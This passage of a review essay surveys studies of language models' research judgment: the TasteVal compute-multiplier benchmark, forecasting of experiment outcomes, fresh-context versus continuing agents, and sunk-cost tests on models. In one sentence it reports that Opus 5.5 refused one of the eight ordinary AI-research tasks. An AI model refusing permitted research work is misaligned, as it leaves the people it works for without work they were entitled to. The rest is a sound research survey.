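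Later in a project, a new question often comes from a surprise in the data. The Basque team changed its question in month four because somebody noticed that many of the pages were in Spanish, which no summary of the field would have suggested. None of these studies gave a model four months of a project's notes and raw data and asked it whether the team was still working on the right question. A model that is mediocre at inventing questions from the literature might do considerably better when the notes and data already contain evidence for a new question, if it identifies that evidence and concludes that the old question was wrong.

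## How well models choose and interpret experiments

Once a team has its question, each experiment produces a result within hours or days, so researchers can measure whether a model's choices work instead of asking whether experts like them. TasteVal, a benchmark Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, measures this by giving a model a fixed problem and limited computing time. The best model outperformed the human experts, which is the most favourable evidence so far on models' taste.

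### A researcher that never sees the code

In most tests of AI research, a model that plans well can still fail because it programs badly. Jaffe and Sherburn avoided this by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The Researcher never sees the code, and the Coder may not suggest experiments or interpret results. If a description leaves out something important, the Coder sends it back instead of guessing. Two other models check the messages in each direction for violations of these rules.

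The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, fine-tuning models and defending them against hostile prompts. They are secret so that no model can train on them, but the published sample task behind the Basque example shows what they are like. The Researcher picks 500 million tokens from a pool of about five billion in nine languages, and a small model trained on them has to predict clean text well in all nine. In the sample exchange, the Researcher first asks for a plain baseline with an equal share for each language and no filtering. Basque has too little text to fill its share, so the Coder uses all of it about one and a half times. The Researcher then reads the score for each language and decides what to try next.

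A run ends when the experiments have used 40 hours on a single H100 GPU or when 120 hours have passed, with no other limit on how long the Researcher can think. The Researcher sees its score on a validation set, but the final result depends on a hidden test set. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs on each task, and recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then directed the same Coder on the same budget without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the models were compared with only the best attempt.

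### Taste measured in computing time

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them to reach the same result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore define taste as the saving in computing time. If s is the final score of whichever run did worse, the compute multiplier is

M = (GPU hours the expert needed to reach s) ÷ (GPU hours the model needed to reach s),

where the run that did worse counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose the expert finishes with a certain score after 40 hours, and the model reaches that score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20, or 2x. If the model instead finishes with a score that the expert had reached after 10 hours, it is 10/40, or 0.25x. A model's overall figure is a geometric mean, so 4x on one task and 1x on another would give 2x.

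This comparison works badly for models far from the expert's level. Two models that pass the expert's best score after 20 hours both get 2x, even if one then improves much more. The researchers therefore compared the newest models with Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, and converted the results into expert units.

| | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (naive solution = 0, expert = 1) | Experiments proposed per run | Experiments cancelled per run |
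|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 23.6 | 1.55 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 23.9 | 0.62 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25.3 | 0.14 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22.4 | 1.25 |
| Best human experts | 1 | 1 | 48.8 | 5.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44.0 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 84.8 | 0.00 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the standard set-up whose interval is entirely above 1. It refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier is 2.25 when everyone is scored on only the other seven. The intervals are wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the other agents and the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run.

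The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), after doubling every 14 months before that. Final scores from the same runs have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear change of pace. Between GPT-5 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about nineteenfold while the final score roughly doubled, probably because each further improvement takes longer to find, so a slightly better solution can represent many hours of an expert's time. The three-month figure is therefore a fair measure of growth in the computing time models save, but not of how fast their solutions are improving.

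### Telling progress from noise

The multiplier combines choosing experiments and interpreting results, and the models seem weaker at interpretation. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. In the Basque project, it might have accepted the small drop at eight passes as real and planned the next week around it.

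Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. Bundling runs makes it harder to drop an idea halfway, and Fable 5.1 typically cancelled an experiment only when the code had a bug. The experts cancelled about 11% of the experiments they proposed, compared with 7% for Opus 5.5 and less than 3% for Fable 5.1. These decisions involved a few hours of computing time, so they are only weak evidence of whether a model would abandon a line of work that had taken weeks.

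A model can have these habits and still do well on TasteVal because the tasks are designed so that scoring adds little noise, and a lucky run probably does less damage than it would in most research. Models also make some judgments about results well. At the end of a run, the Researcher can choose which solution to submit. The strongest models usually chose one close to their best on the hidden test, while many middling models chose one that had only looked good on the validation set.

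More thinking helped with both design and interpretation. Opus 5.0 scored 0.58x at low reasoning effort, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at maximum. In another version, the Researcher had to keep working while an experiment ran, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing results, listed in advance the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and searched the literature more widely. On six tasks, this version was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum effort and cost 53% more, but the interval was wide (0.86 to 2.18), so it may have been no better.

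These habits are promising for fresh-context models because they leave a useful record. A later reader who finds "expect a gain of 0.02, stop if there is none after two hours" can see what the experiment was supposed to test.

### Optimisation or taste

The AI researchers David Pfau and Dylan Hadfield-Menell have objected that TasteVal measures optimisation rather than taste. They have a good case, because somebody else has already chosen the problem and supplied a number to improve, and scoring a solution usually takes less than ten minutes. The sample task leaves no room for a turning point like the Basque team's discovery of the Spanish pages, because anyone who reads its instructions learns at the start that pages may contain passages in other languages, and no discovery during the run could change the task's goal.

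An analysis of novelty by Jaffe and Sherburn gives the objection some support. They had another model, Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 submissions by 18 models into four classes:

- tuned, which follows an existing recipe and adjusts the settings;
- composed, which combines known parts in a way that nobody has published;
- modified, which changes the structure of at least one known part;
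- invented, which has at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

No submission counted as invented. Neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including failed ones.

But the human experts didn't invent anything either. 20% of their submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The lack of invention therefore reflects the tasks, or what anyone can do in 40 GPU hours, and isn't evidence that models are less inventive than experts. It does mean that a good score on TasteVal is poor evidence that a model could supply a new idea when a project needs one.

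The models also had a clear target, which most researchers don't have. To measure how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks. The Researcher was told that there was a hidden score but not how it was calculated, and it had no validation set. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also harsh on the models, because the experts had worked on the normal versions and might have done just as much worse on the messy ones.

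Both models built their own tests in almost every run of the messy tasks. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its own training data, and its tests often predicted the real score poorly. Deciding how to measure progress is part of research taste, and Opus 5.0, the newer model, seems to have done it better, but both models lost a similar share of their multiplier.

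Despite this objection, doing well on TasteVal takes some taste. Olah counts choosing how to attack a problem as part of taste, and these tasks require that. Simple tuning doesn't get a model very far. Most submissions from runs below 0.5x were tuned, while most from better runs were composed. Older models such as o1 often spent the rest of their budget adjusting the settings of their first working solution. After the thirtieth GPU hour, 21% of GPT-5 runs improved their chosen solution, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1 runs, so newer models are better at finding something worthwhile to do once the obvious ideas have run out.

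The distinction between choosing problems and choosing experiments matters a lot for forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress, the chance of a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last, rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models improve as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments. That is doubtful, because strong models did much worse on questions than on designs in Hall and Myers's comparison. Forecasters have other reasons to expect rapid progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of how much AI is already speeding up work at Anthropic. Its authors expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to do better with AI researchers alone than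 with the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Jaffe and Sherburn list other limits, some of which make the models look better and some worse. Real AI research uses far more than one GPU, and the tasks involve no coordination with other agents. On the other hand, they made little effort to find the best set-up for each model, and they spent about thirty times as much on each expert's run as on each Opus 5.5 run. Their measure also concerns experiments run one after another. Running a sequence twice as fast helps more than doubling the number of GPUs, because a researcher can learn from each result before planning the next experiment.

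### Working from reports and logs

Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether a Researcher is at a disadvantage when it knows its experiments only from someone else's reports. It should be if research depends on tacit knowledge of the work, because it can't notice an odd line in a log or see how the code handles a strange case. For comparison, they had Opus 4.8 do both jobs, writing and running its own code on the same budget. It scored 0.80x this way and 0.84x as a Researcher working through the Coder. The ratio of the second score to the first is 1.05, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.67, so there is no sign that dividing the work lowered the score, although it could still have lowered it by up to about 30%.

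Compared with the setup that used a separate Coder, the agent that worked alone did about three times as many training runs but scored its solutions about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score. Having to describe each experiment to another agent may have imposed discipline, as writing a plan often does for people. Dividing the work cost an average of $190 per run, against $101 for the agent that worked alone. The comparison is imperfect because the agent that worked alone used maximum reasoning effort for everything, whereas the separate Coder used a lower setting.

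The Coder was also a kind of fresh-context agent. The system started it for each experiment and shut it down after the report, although its earlier code stayed on the machine. Unlike many research notes, its reports had to describe what it had done and observed, give the data behind every graph in a table, and leave out explanations and advice. This format suits a reader who needs to reach an independent conclusion, and it may explain why the Researcher lost so little by not doing the work itself.

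The human experts asked more questions about work in progress than the models did. A third agent, the Liaison, could answer questions about a running experiment by reading the Coder's recent transcript, but it had no memory from one question to the next. Every expert used it, with a median of 28 questions per run. Only 69% of the model runs included any questions, with a median of four among those that did. It isn't clear whether the models needed less information or failed to notice what they were missing. A fresh-context model reading a project record also has to decide how much to look up, so a tendency to ask too little would be a handicap there too.

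This experiment separates planning from coding, but the Researcher still had access to its earlier reasoning. Another side experiment comes closer to removing that access. Jaffe and Sherburn took 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks and asked models to predict the validation score of each one. The models could read the task, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of the experiments before it. They had not conducted the run themselves, or at least had no memory of it.

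The researchers scored each prediction by

error = |predicted score − actual score| ÷ average change between consecutive earlier scores,

with a maximum of 2. If the scores in a run had typically changed by 0.04 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that was wrong by 0.01 would have an error of 0.25. Always guessing that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608. No forecaster could reach zero, because the same experiment produces slightly different scores each time. By repeating 24 experiments nine times each, the researchers estimated that at least 0.211 of the error is unavoidable.

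The latest models have an error of roughly 0.41, which closes about half of the gap between these figures. This slightly overstates their progress, because guessing that the best score so far will repeat gives an error of only 0.561. Measured from that baseline, they have closed closer to 40% of the gap. But the estimate of the unavoidable error is probably too low, because it ignores variation in how the Coder interprets a description, so the models may be closer to the limit than they appear.

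Prediction matters because a researcher who already knows what an experiment will show doesn't need to run it. But progress has been fairly slow, with the error falling by about 0.05 a year. On the researchers' fitted curve, models don't close 90% of the gap until late 2030. Better prediction from logs therefore probably explains only part of the recent rise in the compute multiplier.

The result is encouraging for written records, but the selection of cases favoured them. Jaffe and Sherburn wanted descriptions that a reader could understand alone, so they excluded every experiment whose description referred to an earlier one. That removed many of the experiments that depended most on the project's history. They also didn't ask the agent that had conducted each run for its own prediction, so we don't know whether its memory would have helped. Every model could read the log, so the experiment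 doesn't show how much the log contributed, unlike the comparison by Wang and colleagues.

### What the Researcher remembered

TasteVal's main result comes from persistent agents. A typical run took 48 hours, and most models kept a continuing context, which Jaffe and Sherburn limited to 200,000 tokens. When the context filled up, the system compacted it with the model provider's method or, if there was none, deleted the oldest messages but kept the task instructions. The Researcher could also write notes to itself in files. Opus 5.5 therefore beat the experts while carrying much of its experience from one experiment to the next, so the 2.3x figure may not apply to a model that starts each experiment with a fresh context.

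Two preliminary tests suggest that this memory may not have mattered much. Models that can read around a million tokens did no better with their full context than with 200,000 tokens. The researchers also built a simpler set-up for older models, such as GPT-4, that couldn't reliably manage a long run. On each turn, the system gives the model the task description and a history of earlier experiments and their outcomes, and the model writes only the next experiment. This is almost exactly a fresh-context model with a project record. o1 and o3 each did as well in this set-up as in the original one.

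The researchers give no figures for either test. o1 and o3 are also weak researchers, at 0.07x and 0.08x. A model that spends most of its budget adjusting its first solution has few plans or hunches to lose between experiments. Opus 5.5 presumably has more of both, so wiping its context might hurt its work more, though Opus 5.5 might also make better use of the history it reads.

A TasteVal run is also unusually easy to record. A current model proposes about 24 experiments, each with a written description and a report, and the goal never changes. A fresh reader could probably read the whole history at the start of every episode, so nobody would have to guess which details will matter later. By contrast, the Basque team would have hundreds of reports after four months, and the filtered pages from week five would be easy to overlook.

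## Whether the model that did the work judges it better than a fresh reader

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) compared models' judgment with a fresh reader's on experiments the models had proposed but not yet run. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn) didn't make this comparison for the Researcher's own experiments.

### Seven papers and 415 small experiments

Kanke gave six models seven papers on language processing. The papers first appeared in August and September 2026, so the models could find little follow-up work to repeat. Working alone, a model read a paper and its code, searched the literature, and proposed five small experiments to test whether a direction deserved a larger study. Each plan included a hypothesis, a method and a "registered event", which would occur if one named statistic passed a threshold set in advance. The model then estimated the probability of each event and ranked the experiments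 by how worthwhile they were.

A new instance of the same model made the same forecasts and ranking. This fresh reader saw the paper and the five plans, but not the code or the proposer's reasoning, and it couldn't search the literature.

Other model instances then attempted every experiment, with up to 45 minutes on one GPU for each. These included the experiments that the proposer had ranked last, which researchers rarely run, so the results could show whether the less favoured ideas did better. All but three of the 415 experiments produced a result. Kanke reran the code on a clean machine to decide whether each event had occurred, and three models audited the results and ranked each set of five by research value.

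Most of the proposals were modest. About 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and 5% opened a new direction. Other models rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but judged that only 73 of those went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would think of. For one paper, on faster text generation, the four larger models each made one attempt alone and one as a team, and all eight attempts began with the same check of an argument in the appendix.

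### Forecasting the results

Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score,

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 0.5 would score 0.25.

The proposers scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from a base rate that assigned every experiment the rate at which events had occurred for the other six papers. But the fresh readers did almost as well. The proposers' score was 0.006 lower than theirs, with a 95% interval from 0.021 lower to 0.009 higher, so the proposers may have had no advantage. Even a lead of 0.021 would be less than half the 0.048 by which they beat the base rate.

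| Model that wrote the plans | Events that occurred | Proposer's Brier score | Fresh instance of the same model | Average forecast of six fresh models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.133 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.160 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | 0.205 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | 0.188 |
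| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | 0.187 |

The fresh instance did slightly better than the proposer for three models and worse for the other three. Most of the proposers' small lead comes from Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3. Which model made the forecast seems to have mattered more than whether it had written the plan. All five of the other models forecast GPT-6 Luna's experiments better than GPT-6 Luna did, and the average forecast of six fresh models scored 0.179 overall, better than the proposers.

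Scores for different models' plans aren't comparable, because the models set different tests. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the bound of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is stricter than requiring the estimate itself to pass. Their experiments therefore passed less often, which made the outcomes easier to forecast. Someone who answered 20% for every GPT-6 Astra experiment would have scored 0.16 without reading any of them.

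Forecasting a registered event is also different from judging whether an experiment is worth doing. Four of the experiments tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers read all four results as evidence that they do, but the registered event occurred only in the three experiments with a threshold of 5 percentage points. In the fourth, the proposer had set the threshold at 8 points.

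### Choosing the best experiment

Kanke found no evidence that a proposer's first choice beat the fresh reader's. In 38% of cases, the proposer's first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. This suggests some taste, although the first choice beat the experiment that the proposer had written first by only 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. The models rated the first choices as sound, valuable and new no more often than random picks.

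The proposers tended to write obvious experiments first and rank them highest. They ranked the first experiment they had written highest in 47% of cases, and the fresh readers ranked the same experiment highest in 39%. The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so the 38% may partly reflect a preference all these models share.

The proposers did better than the fresh readers in one respect. They chose experiments that were both original and went beyond the paper about as often as expected by chance, while the fresh readers chose them less often than chance. Matching chance is hardly evidence of good taste, but a project that let fresh readers choose between written plans might drift towards obvious experiments.

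### What the proposers had not experienced

The plans were unusually good records because each one had to contain everything another model would need to carry out the experiment. Each plan therefore held nearly all the information relevant to predicting the outcome, and Kanke acknowledges that this may partly explain the forecasting result. The Basque team's note "quality filter, no gain" has too little detail for another model to carry out the experiment.

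The proposers had also read and searched, but they hadn't run anything, so they lacked the hands-on experience that Chekhov brought to Glasgow.

Many of the proposers were nearly fresh readers themselves. Each model also worked as a team, in which two instances drafted experiments, a third criticised them, and a fourth, the lead, chose and revised the final five and made the forecasts. The lead had read the paper, the drafts and the criticism, but hadn't searched the literature or looked at the code. Teams produced 210 of the 415 experiments, and the overall comparison counts their leads as proposers, so it would understate any advantage from doing the preparatory work.

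All the quality labels came from models, and two of the three auditors were among the models under test. This is a bigger problem for the first choices than for the forecasts, because whether a forecast event had occurred was determined from a number in the rerun. In a small check, the auditors caught eight of ten defects that another model had planted. The proposers also knew that all five experiments would run, so they had little reason to think hard about the ranking.

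The study is therefore fairly good evidence that writing a plan teaches a model little that a complete plan doesn't convey. It is much weaker evidence that the same is true of an agent that has spent weeks looking at results.

### Predicting what researchers did next

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, a University of Chicago paper, studies longer histories, but of human work. Its dataset, ResearchTrails, draws on the code repositories of 599 papers from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A language model read each project's code changes in order and grouped them into research decisions, such as replacing part of a method or adding a comparison. The dataset contains 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. The project teams later replaced or abandoned about 24% of them.

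The researchers showed a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a project's earlier decisions and asked it to predict the next one. Another model compared the prediction with the actual decision, giving 0 to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and 0 to 2 for making the same kind of change. For example, if the team switched to a training algorithm called AdamW and the model had suggested comparing AdamW with the current algorithm first, the prediction would score 2 for the part and 1 for the kind of change, for a total of 3 out of 4.

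Predictions improved as the model was given more of the project's history, but only up to about three to five earlier decisions. If a short history is enough, a fresh reader has little to catch up on. But a small model may be unable to use a longer one. Longer histories probably also add little because they contain very little about results. The researchers removed the output from notebooks and kept only basic details of log files, such as their size. A similar history of the Basque project would show that someone built a filter and later deleted it, but not how the filter had scored.

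The researchers also tested whether experience from other projects helps early in a project. They had Claude Opus 5 distil one set of general lessons from the histories of 19 projects and another from final papers. The predictor then read one of the two sets, plus the first one to three decisions of a new project.

| Guidance for the predictor | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
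| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 |
| Lessons from final papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Lessons from histories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 |
| Lessons from histories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 |

Lessons from histories beat lessons from final papers by an average of 0.29, as one would expect if papers leave out most failures. Shuffling the order of the decisions removed most of the benefit. With lessons from histories, the model did better after seeing one decision than it did after seeing three without them. So people can pass on at least some of their experience of how projects unfold to a model through written text.

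The predictions were still poor. To test the scoring, the researchers created suggestions that deliberately acted on a different part of the project from the real decision, and these averaged 2.39, well above the predictor's best score of 1.70. The score also measures only similarity to what people did, so a prediction can get full marks for matching a decision that the team later abandoned and none for a better idea that the team missed. Since no agent had worked on any of these projects, the study can't show whether one that had would predict better than a fresh reader.

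### Continuing and fresh agents on the same tasks

Some other experiments compare continuing agents with fresh ones, although they measure results over a whole task instead of individual judgments. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes per task. One version of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout the series, while the other started every task with nothing from the earlier ones, not even notes.

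A quarter of the way through a task, the continuing agents led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale, but by the end the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 submitted clearly better final solutions when it continued (by 7.6 points). The other four agents' averages changed by less than one point. Most of the early lead came from producing a first working solution sooner, and sometimes a better one. When Qin and colleagues removed both advantages, no agent kept a lead. Memory therefore helped the agents get started, but showed no sign of helping them choose what to try next.

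This is a different kind of memory from the kind a long project needs, since lessons from one task might not apply to the next. Qin and colleagues also tested written memory on one series by giving fresh agents cards that summarised earlier experiments. Compared with cards from unrelated tasks, cards from related tasks improved the first solution for three of four agents but didn't reliably improve the final one. In one case, a very specific card led Sonnet 4.6 to stick with a weaker type of model. Most of these comparisons ran only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

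Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Investigate Next*, studied a setting closer to a long project. Their system, MIRA, uses a fresh instance of a model for every decision about what to investigate. That instance reads evidence selected from the project's repository and writes a work order with an objective, an approach and criteria for success. Another fresh instance does the work and leaves a handover note. They compared MIRA with Codex, a coding agent that worked in one continuing session with the same model and tools.

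MIRA found a better design than Codex in a 24-hour project on one type of neural network and in a 48-hour project on another. It also did better on 30 difficult proofs, solving all of them in each of three trials. However, Codex had stopped much earlier on the proofs, and most of the gap disappeared when Samanta and colleagues made it continue until it had written as much as MIRA. The remaining gap came mainly from four problems. On these, Codex tended to extend or repair its existing line of proof, while MIRA more often went back to earlier evidence and tried something else.

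These results are encouraging for fresh contexts, but they don't show that freshness caused the improvement. MIRA also makes the model reason explicitly about what to do next, which a continuing agent could do too, and each design project provided only one comparison. At least for a day or two, a model that makes each decision in a fresh context from a well-kept record can direct research as well as an ordinary continuing session. In later experiments, Samanta and colleagues trained the decision-maker using the progress made several investigations after each choice. Each decision still had a fresh context, but the episode was long in Carlsmith's sense, so only the untrained version has the safety advantage of short episodes.

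Continuing agents can also do better than fresh ones if the notes are poor. *ScholarStack* (2026) compared three ways of carrying understanding from one research task to the next. On literature reviews, an agent that kept its conversation scored 0.59 for citation coverage, while fresh sessions using the agent's own notes scored 0.39. When judging whether an idea was new, they scored 0.80 and 0.68 for identifying overlap with earlier work. A structured record beat both, scoring 0.72 for citation coverage and 0.93 for identifying overlap. In this case, the format of the record mattered as much as whether the agent remembered the work.

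*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) reports a smaller effect of the same kind. When the system put past attempts into a form that let the prompt cover more of them, 12.0% of new attempts after the first tenth of a run beat the best so far, compared with 9.7% under ordinary compaction, which used about as many tokens.

Having done the work could also make a model worse at checking it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session that saw only the finished piece scored 28.6%, one review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. Only the difference between the fresh review and the second review is statistically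 reliable. Song first reported a wider advantage for fresh sessions but narrowed the claim after finding that the records of one run couldn't be verified. Finding planted errors is much simpler than judging a research plan, so the study is weak evidence either way.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares what the agent that has done the work and a fresh reader would each do next, several weeks into the same project. To test this, researchers could let an agent work on something like the Basque project with a continuing context, and pause it whenever it has to choose an experiment, decide whether to keep the filter, or reconsider the question. A fresh instance of the same model would make each decision from the project's ordinary notes, and a second fresh instance would also be able to search the full log. Whenever the three disagreed, the researchers would copy the project,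 carry out each choice with the same computing budget, and have assessors compare the results without knowing who had made each choice.

The notes would have to be the ones the agent normally writes, because plans as complete as those in Kanke's study would hide the problem. Every version should get the same amount of time to think, since extra effort explained most of MIRA's lead on the proofs. If the reader with only the notes did worse than the reader with the log, the notes must be leaving out something useful. If the continuing agent beat both, it would be benefiting from already having the project's history in view, or from having followed it as it happened.

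If the continuing agent's choice really is better in 60% of disagreements, the experiment would need about 200 of them to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from an even split. Collecting that many is feasible for choices between experiments that take a few hours each. For choices between research questions, each disagreement could require running two copies of a project for months.

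## Knowing when to abandon a line of work

Fresh contexts may help most when a team has to decide whether to drop a failing line of work, because they don't remember the effort already put into it. The member of the Basque team who built the quality filter might spend another week on a fourth version because the first three took so much work. But a fresh context may also not know what has already failed. If that member leaves and the notes don't mention the filter, a newcomer may build the same one in month three and spend a week finding out that it doesn't work. Both risks matter in practice, since the teams in the ResearchTrails dataset later replaced or abandoned about a quarter of their decisions.

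### Commitment to a failing choice

Psychologists call the first mistake escalation of commitment, after an experiment Barry Staw published in 1976. Participants played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million of research money to give to one of two divisions. Some participants chose the division themselves, while others learned that someone else had chosen it. They then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Participants gave a failing division far more if they had chosen it themselves.

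The effect has not replicated consistently. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), repeated the experiment with 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants put more money into successful divisions, and it made no difference who had chosen them. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a list of attempts to repeat Staw's study, includes one from 2022 with mixed results, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support. Staw had the people who chose a division justify their choice in writing, but Białek and colleagues left that step out. This difference may matter for research models, because a model that keeps a project record writes such justifications all the time.

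*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years to test whether new managers give up on bad loans sooner. After senior executives left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. Losses and write-offs did not predict departures, which makes it less likely that banks with bad loans were simply firing their managers. But a bank could still have replaced its executives and cleaned up its loans as part of the same change of policy.

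Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* deals with that problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left because they had reached retirement age. The new chiefs also set aside more for future losses and lent less. But a new chief can blame early losses on the previous one, and so has a reason to report them promptly and perhaps exaggerate them. These studies therefore show that newcomers abandon old commitments more readily, but not that they judge those commitments better. Banks also keep detailed records of their loans, so a new manager probably loses much less information than a newcomer to a research project would.

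### Sunk-cost tests on language models

Language models have no money or reputation to lose, but they learned from the writing of people who do. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's scenario 2,000 times on o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Of the $20 million, the model gave a failing division slightly less on average if it had chosen that division itself ($4.65 million) than if it had inherited the choice ($5.18 million). Successful divisions got about $14 million. In 500 further trials, an executive asked the model for advice on a plan to put more money into a failing division, and the model never agreed with the plan.

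The model behaved very differently in some other settings. When two instances discussed the investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. In another version, the model played an executive who had championed the failing division for over twenty years and held stock options tied to it, and gave that division an average of 69% of the new money. This may only show that the model can play a role, since the character stood to gain from the investment. The result for instances deciding as equals is more worrying for research systems in which models discuss plans together, but it comes from one model and one scenario.

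Later tests also gave conflicting results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports almost no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B in any of twelve versions of a test. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Qwen3 32B had to decide when to switch goals, and like people it persisted with its current goal after switching had become the better choice. The form of the test could explain the difference. A model can recognise a short story about wasted money as a textbook puzzle, but when it pursues a goal over many steps, its context fills with evidence of that pursuit.

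Xiao and Yu (2026) tested the effect of such evidence directly in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents and a question that took four steps to answer. Before an agent started, they filled its history with either ten steps of work that led to a dead end or neutral work of the same form and length. The agent then had 12 actions, and they counted it as having switched strategy if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive line of work.

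Eight of the nine models tested switched every time after the neutral history. After the dead end, eight of the nine switched less often, by 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 17.4 for GLM-5, 15.0 for Claude Opus 5 and between 3.6 and 8.0 for five others. Some of the smaller drops may be noise.

Xiao and Yu also presented the same work to the agent as either its own or someone else's, and found no detectable difference in switching. In Staw's account, people stay with a failing choice because they made it, but these agents seem to continue whatever kind of work their context contains, whoever did it. This weakens the case for fresh contexts, because a new instance that starts by reading the full log of a dead end may continue down it as the old one would have. A fresh context would help only if the instance started from something shorter than the log.

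### Mistakes left in the context

Models can also copy their own errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning, and they studied it with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of many common words a whole number. On each turn it sees one word and adds that word's number to a running total. If it gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, the number of steps it can take with an even chance of making no mistake is

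H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p),

which is about 69 for p = 0.99. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet it had less than an even chance of being free of mistakes within 15 turns. Its accuracy was falling as it went along.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when all the earlier answers were right, so a long context does some harm by itself. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models largely overcame the length problem but still copied errors. Asking models to check their work didn't fully stop the copying, but removing the earlier turns reduced it.

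Reasoning models did much better. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The system deletes their reasoning from previous turns, and they didn't refer back to their earlier answers, so each turn was close to a fresh start. Most leading models now reason before they answer, and this kind of copying is probably much rarer than it was in 2025. But a failed experiment, unlike a wrong sum, contains useful information, and a model that ignores its history misses the warning.

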